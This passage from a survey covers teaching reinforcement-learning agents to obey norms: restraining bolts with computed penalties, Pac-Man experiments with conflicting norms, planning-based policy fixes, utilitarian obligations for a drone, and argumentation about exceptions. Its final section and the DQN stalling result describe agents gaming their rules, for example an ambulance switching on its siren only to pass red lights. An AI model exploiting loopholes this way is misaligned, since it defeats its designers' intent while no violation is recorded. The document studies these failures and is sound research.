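*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) computes the penalties from the designer's ranking of the norms. It treats minimizing the discounted number of violations of each norm as a separate objective. The desired policy is the one that does best on the highest-ranked norm. Lower-ranked norms break ties in order, and the task reward comes last.

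The computation takes place before training:

1. Convex hull value iteration calculates the policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the expected return. This version stores a set of vectors, each of which lists the expected violations of every norm and the expected task reward under one policy.
2. The program uses the ranking to select the desired policy π\* from this set.
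3. A linear program finds the smallest total of penalties r₁ + … + r_N under which π\* beats every other policy in the set by a small margin ε:

w · V(π\*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε, with w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1).

V is the vector of a policy's values, with violations counted as negative numbers, and the task reward has a fixed weight of 1.

The merchant with the tree and the rock illustrates this with one norm. The first step removes stalling, which earns less than "ore only" and causes no fewer violations. "Ore only" has no violations and a task return of 75.4. "Ore and wood" has a discounted violation count of γ⁴ ≈ 0.656 and a return of 143.0. The linear program requires 75.4 ≥ 143.0 − 0.656r + ε, which gives the threshold of 103.14 again, plus a small margin.

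For the two pacifist norms, the method produced penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values the researchers had set by hand. In another test, a norm to reach the market before sunset conflicted with a lower-ranked norm to avoid dangerous areas. The merchant passed through the first dangerous area, because there was no other way to the market, and avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources.

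The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. The merchant already has a reason to reach the market, because it earns money there. A penalty only has to be large enough to make the agent comply when its other rewards are taken into account, so the size of the penalty does not indicate how important the norm is.

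This computation took about two and a half hours on one processor core with up to 256 gigabytes of memory, for two norms on one small map. In the worst case, the set of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, so computing the penalties requires a model of the environment even though the agent learns without one.

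Separate Q-values for each norm make it possible to switch norms on and off. In a third test, the norms forbade the merchant to cut wood for the first 15 steps, then permitted it to cut some. The merchant passed the first tree and cut the second. After such a change, the software may have to solve the linear program again, but it doesn't have to repeat the computationally demanding first step. However, the stored Q-values predict what happens if the agent goes on to follow its old policy. Choices based on them are at least as good as the old policy under the new penalties, but may not be the best possible.

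### What the theorem guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms never conflict, some policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm at once. If they do conflict, an optimal policy under the computed penalties minimises violations in the order the norms are ranked. A worst-case shield instead prevents violations in every run, including during training, if its abstraction is correct.

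The minimum that the bolt guarantees depends on what the environment allows and may be well above zero. It is also an average over many runs, so a single run can contain many violations. Discounting also makes later violations count for less. On the map with four dangerous areas, the merchant accepted one violation to prevent two later ones. With γ = 0.9, if the later ones had been ten and twelve steps away, they would have counted as 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.63 violations, and the merchant would have chosen them instead.

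The theorem applies to an optimal policy, which Q-learning reaches only in the limit. A policy after a finite amount of training may do worse, as the miniature Pac-Man agent did under the supervisor's penalties. Nothing prevents violations during training, because the agent learns the penalty for a violation by committing it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that the agent learns in a simulator before it acts in the real world.

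In exchange, a bolt still ranks the options when every action breaks some norm and a worst-case shield has nothing to permit.

### Conflicting norms in Pac-Man

Tables of Q-values are impractical for large environments, and bolts make the tables even larger. Ten norms with three automaton states each would multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) therefore train neural networks with DQN and PPO. The networks receive the states of the automata as additional inputs, and the penalties become part of the reward.

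Convex hull value iteration is infeasible at this size, so the researchers search for penalties by trial and error. A program proposes a set of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains five policies with them, scores the results, and uses the scores to choose the next set. It does this 100 times for each norm base. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a search can require about 2,500 core-hours. The search is still feasible because the runs can proceed in parallel and need no model.

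The search also allows the designer to drop strict rankings. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, just as Pac-Man never left his starting position. The researchers instead score a policy by

(average game score / maximum score) + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided),

where a more important norm has a higher rank and b determines how much more it counts. They set b to 10. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking.

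If the formula is applied to the car, with collisions as the only norm at rank 1, a successful trip adds at most 1 to the score and a collision subtracts b. With b = 10, the car would drive as long as the risk of a collision was below 10% per trip, which is far too lenient. The formula thus lets the car leave the garage, but someone still has to decide how much risk a trip is worth. In Pac-Man, raising b only slightly improved compliance with the more important norm and led to many more violations of the less important one.

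The tests used a maze with two ghosts, each of which Pac-Man could eat twice. Besides the vegan norm, they included a "hungry" norm, which requires him to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. The two conflict, and "hungry" has priority, so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost. The last pair of tests included a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. Each row averages the results of 20 trained policies with 10,000 games each.

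| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | Vegan violations per game | Hungry violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 84% | 1,490 | 3.71 | 0.65 |
| none | PPO | 85% | 1,498 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| vegan | DQN | 93% | 869 | 0.0089 | – |
| vegan | PPO | 89% | 839 | 0.0048 | – |
| hungry | DQN | 82% | 1,438 | – | 0.12 |
| hungry | PPO | 83% | 1,441 | – | 0.06 |
| hungry and vegan | DQN | 18% | 44 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
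| hungry and vegan | PPO | 82% | 909 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| hungry and vegan, with pause | DQN | 77% | 856 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| hungry and vegan, with pause | PPO | 90% | 1,030 | 1.10 | 0.03 |

With only the vegan norm in force, violations fell by more than 99% under either algorithm. The agents' average score also fell, because eating ghosts provides up to 800 of the 1,795 available points, but they won more games than before. The supervised Pac-Man of 2022 ate 0.043 ghosts per game in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid.

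With conflicting norms, PPO came close to the ideal of one eaten ghost, while DQN won only 18% of its games. The hungry norm requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The DQN agent broke this norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in at least half of its games it did neither, and its score never reached 100. This is a new form of stalling. Penalising violations removes the reward for delay, but the agent still benefits from putting off a deadline that it controls.

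The researchers tuned the penalties for PPO, which may have put DQN at a disadvantage, but DQN also did worse with penalties set by hand. It recovered to 77% when the researchers added the pause, although the conflict was the same, so the two norms did not make its failure inevitable.

In another series of experiments, DQN agents learned from images of the game. They followed the vegan norm almost perfectly, with 0.0009 violations per game. They had more trouble with the vegetarian norm, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. Training from images failed when the norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the hungry deadline comes long after the decisions that caused it, and the agents did not learn the connection.

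Even in these tests, the simulator rather than the network signalled to the automata when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. On a real road, a program would have to detect violations from camera images, and its errors would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. The deep-learning version also adds all penalties to a single reward, because standard deep reinforcement learning software does not support several objectives. It therefore has no separate Q-values to switch off, so the agent must retrain when a norm changes.

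## Repairing a trained policy so that it obeys norms

A new norm may come into force before there is time to retrain the agent. A normative supervisor can enforce it at once but checks only the next action. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe policy fixing, which plans several steps ahead and departs from the trained policy only where the norm requires. Their example is a self-driving car that obeys all traffic rules but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. A policy fix would keep the car in service until its developers had trained a new policy.

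### What counts as a fix

Every violation carries a penalty p. The cost of an alternative policy π′ is the total penalty in the worst run the environment could produce from now on:

cost(π′) = max over runs of Σ p(s),

where the sum covers the states s that the run visits. A policy fix is a policy with the lowest cost. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that stays closest to the trained policy's ranking of actions, which the Q-values provide. A fix with a cost of zero is called strict.

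A strict fix may not exist, or it may keep the agent from reaching its goal. Adam and Eiter's experiments therefore use a second version, which maximises expected reward minus cost. The program replaces the expected reward with the policy's ranking of actions and gives violations more weight.

Finding a plan that works whatever the environment does is extremely hard in general (EXPSPACE-complete). Adam and Eiter therefore plan only k steps ahead. By default, the agent carries out the first action of the plan, and the program then computes a new plan.

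### One fix in Pac-Man

Suppose the vegan norm is in force and Pac-Man stands at a junction. One scared ghost is two cells to the west, and another is five cells to the east, in a corridor without side exits. A long, empty corridor leads north. The policy ranks east first, because there is food there, and north second. The program plans three steps ahead and assumes that each ghost can move one cell per step.

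1. The program receives the layout of the nearby cells, the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the policy's ranking.
2. It generates sequences of three moves and works out where each would take Pac-Man.
3. It checks each sequence against everything the ghosts could do. If Pac-Man goes east twice, one ghost can be in the next cell ahead of him and the other at the junction behind him. At the third step he can go on, wait or turn back, and in each case a ghost can run into him. All other sequences that begin with a step east can fail too.
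4. Among the safe sequences, the solver picks the one that best fits the policy's ranking, which is to go north.
5. Pac-Man moves one cell north, and the program plans again.

The supervisor would have missed this trap, and so would a program that planned only two steps ahead.

Like Hatschka and colleagues, Adam and Eiter use answer set programming. The third step needs a technique called saturation, which keeps a plan only if no sequence of ghost moves leads to a violation. Without saturation, the solver could choose the ghosts' moves as well as Pac-Man's, so it would choose harmless moves for the ghosts and accept almost any plan.

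A fix gives no guarantee beyond step k, whereas a shield computed from a winning region has no such limit. A fix can also be more cautious than a shield, because a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose Pac-Man could enter a passage and then turn left or right depending on where a ghost goes. A shield would permit entering the passage, but the planner has to choose the turn in advance, and either choice might fail.

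### Compliance, score and run time

Adam and Eiter tested the vegan norm on a Pac-Man agent that had learned to eat scared ghosts. They used the 20-by-11 maze from the supervisor's tests and a larger 28-by-27 maze with four ghosts. The table shows averages over 1,000 games in which the program read only the cells within a radius of five around Pac-Man.

| Steps planned | Ghosts eaten, smaller maze | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten, larger maze | Games won | Score |
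|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fix | 1.65 | 92% | 1,559 | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 91% | 1,209 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 93% | 1,236 | 0.08 | 83% | 2,126 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,262 | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,257 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

Adam and Eiter point out that planning one step ahead corresponds to the normative supervisor. In the smaller maze, this already prevented almost all violations, and longer plans mainly raised the number of wins. In the larger maze, planning six steps ahead cut the remaining violations by two thirds. The score fell by less than 200 points for each ghost that Pac-Man gave up. On average, the program needed at most 54 milliseconds to compute a fix.

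Looking ahead mattered more in Gardener, a game in which an agent crosses a grid and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. Plants stay still, and frogs move at random. On 100-by-100 grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs, the original policy killed 6.8 of them per run. With a radius of three, planning one step ahead reduced this to 3.3 and planning six steps ahead to 1.5, but the average computing time rose from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. Increasing the radius to five raised the time to 6.5 seconds without further reducing deaths. On grids with only plants, where the program doesn't have to check random movements, six-step planning with a radius of five took 0.4 seconds.

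Policies that weren't learned can also be repaired. In a simulated network, a router discarded the least recently used data whenever its memory was full. Two new norms prohibited it from keeping news too long and from deleting government data too soon. In the busiest of five scenarios, the repairs cut violations of the first norm from 2,352 to 128 and of the second from 99 to none, while the number of requests served from memory fell from 10 to 7. In another scenario, violations of the second norm fell only from 95 to 88, because there was more government data than the memory could hold.

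### Neural networks and the limits of policy fixes

Adam and Eiter's Pac-Man agent used Q-learning, which ranks all actions in a state. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) extend policy fixes to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks control the agents. They also integrate the fixes into the networks' policies, which they describe as teaching the agents norms "on the fly".

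Neufeld and colleagues (2026) identify two limits of both versions. Both need an abstract model of the environment, so someone has to describe in logical rules how the ghosts or frogs can move. Both also handle only maintenance obligations, so they cannot handle achievement obligations like Pac-Man's "hungry" norm. Achievement obligations are awkward for a short-horizon planner anyway, since a six-step plan gives the agent no reason to start early on something due in fifty steps.

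Contrary-to-duty obligations are less of an obstacle. Hatschka and colleagues give each one a soft constraint that applies only after the agent has violated the primary obligation. Adam and Eiter cite this work as evidence that answer set programming suits such obligations, but none of their own experiments includes one.

### An "ought" derived from expected utility

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive obligations from what is best for the agent to do, whereas policy fixes start from a written norm. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, belongs to a family built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". In this logic, an agent ought to see to it that A is true if every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees A.

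An earlier version of the logic defined an agent's obligations using only its best current action. Under that definition, a drone whose best move is towards a hospital might have no obligation to arrive there, because it could still act badly later. The 2024 version assumes that the agent keeps following its optimal policy.

The statement A can include a probability. In the lava gridworld, the optimal policy ends in the lava in 10% of runs. The robot therefore ought to avoid the lava with a probability of at least 90%, but it has no obligation to avoid it with a probability of at least 95%. If the penalty is above 9, the detour is optimal, and the robot ought to avoid the lava with certainty.

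A rule such as "do not enter the lava" applies whatever the rewards are, so an optimal policy may break it. Under Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's definition, an optimal policy cannot violate an obligation, because the policy's own consequences determine what the obligations are. Checking an obligation therefore tests whether the rewards the designers chose commit the agent to the behaviour they intended.

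To check an obligation, a program computes an optimal policy and deletes all other actions from the MDP. A probabilistic model checker then tests whether A holds in the reduced MDP. For a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, this took 21 to 25 seconds. If several policies are optimal, the program examines only one, so it may confirm an obligation that does not hold under another optimal policy.

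### Rerouting a drone

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. It moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else. The fastest route crosses a playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%, but the optimal policy almost never avoids it.

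The program therefore changes the policy and leaves the rewards alone. It treats the probability of each action in each state as an adjustable number and calculates how a small change would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three ways of using this information:

- **Line search** tries mixtures of the safest policy and the fastest one. None that met the 75% requirement earned more than the safest policy itself, about 110 points.
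- **Average gradient** improves safety and reward at the same time. The drone then avoided the playground almost always but earned slightly less than 110.
- **Alternating gradient** improves safety while the probability is below 75% and reward while it is above. This raised the expected reward to almost 120, compared with 142 for the original policy.

With the third method, the probability keeps moving back and forth across the threshold, so the designers must stop at a policy above it. None of the methods limits how far the new policy departs from the old one; Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave that to future work.

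Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested agents that had to discover the rewards while a shield blocked forbidden actions. When the updates followed reward alone, the agents relied on the shield, and without it their average probability of meeting the obligation would have been below 20%. Alternating updates brought this average much closer to the required level. They conclude that one could then remove the shield, but the experiment doesn't quite support this, because the average levelled out below the required level.

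This logic can handle contrary-to-duty obligations with little extra work, because the program can recompute what is optimal from any state the agent ends up in. In one test, the drone ought to move to a checkpoint with a probability of at least 70%. If it slips north instead, it ought to return to the start and try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call the slip a violation, but by their own definition the drone has done its duty once it chooses the action with a 70% chance of success, so the slip is only bad luck.

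### Whose utility defines the obligation?

The repaired drone no longer maximises its reward. If an agent ought to do what its optimal policy guarantees, then under that reward the drone ought to fly over the playground. The follow-up paper, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, resolves this conflict by assuming a second, unwritten reward under which complying is optimal. It also acknowledges that this may be circular, since deciding which runs should receive the second reward may already require a logical statement of the obligation. In practice, the designers write the obligation down first, as they would a norm, and the repair does not use the utility-based definition of "ought".

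The same paper presents a simpler update algorithm, which starts with a policy that meets the obligation and goes through the states one by one. It switches to a higher-reward action only if the probability of meeting the obligation from that state stays above the threshold. The paper proves that the resulting policy meets the obligation and that no single further switch would improve it.

The proof has a gap because the obligation applies to the whole run, while the test covers only the part that remains. Suppose a drone must reach the hospital with a probability of at least 50%, and the wind carries off half of all flights just after take-off. The other half follow a route that always succeeds. Since 50% meets the threshold, the algorithm could switch these remaining flights to a more rewarding route that succeeds half the time, and only a quarter of all flights would then arrive.

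The algorithm can also stop at a policy that is far from the best. Random switches help it escape, but on a six-state example with one of the obligations, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Arguing about exceptions

Someone still has to supply the norms, and the exceptions are often harder to list than the rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, lets several stakeholders, such as a taxi company or the police, contribute them. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a small model of the arguments that stakeholder would make. When the agent does not comply with a norm, these arguments determine whether an exception applies.

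In one example, a norm forbids cars to stop on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception because taxis need to let passengers in and out, but accepts that it doesn't apply to a taxi that is off duty. The police argue that the exception also fails if there is a parking space nearby or the road is fast. An argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated. A taxi on duty may therefore stop on a slow road with no parking nearby. If a parking space is free, the police's argument defeats the taxi company's, and the prohibition applies. When two arguments defeat each other, the outcome depends on a fixed ranking of the stakeholders, which someone has to choose.

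The agent learns from these verdicts much as Neufeld's agents learn from penalties. It can also learn with labels that mark each norm as on, off or left to the avatars. An operator can then change a norm's status after training without replanning. This works only for norms included in training, whereas a policy fix can also enforce a new one.

Alcaraz developed an algorithm called ARIA to reduce the work of writing arguments by hand. It extracts exceptions to norms from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments. The designer still has to know the norms beforehand, because ARIA does not discover them. An algorithm of this kind could also mistake a common violation for an exception, for example if most drivers in the data speed on empty roads.

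### Agents that exploit exceptions

Exceptions also create loopholes. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", a relative of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits its norms without breaking them. For example, an ambulance that may pass a red light with its siren on could switch on the siren just to get home sooner, and the system would record no violation. A merchant exploits its norms in the same way when it leaves its wood on the ground so that it may cut down more trees.

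A policy fix does not prevent this, because the siren is an acceptable solution for a planner that minimises violations. Planning further ahead could even make the problem worse, because the planner could find more such detours.

Alcaraz rejects the reply that designers should simply write better norms, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computer science. He instead proposes countermeasures for reinforcement learning and tests them in small environments. It is hard to stop agents from avoiding norms without also blocking legitimate behaviour. At a crossing, an ambulance carrying a patient may act exactly like one that switches on its siren only to get past the red light. The test environments therefore vary whether the agent or something else triggers the exception, whether the agent could have reached its goal without the exception, and whether a second goal gives the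 agent an independent reason to trigger the exception.
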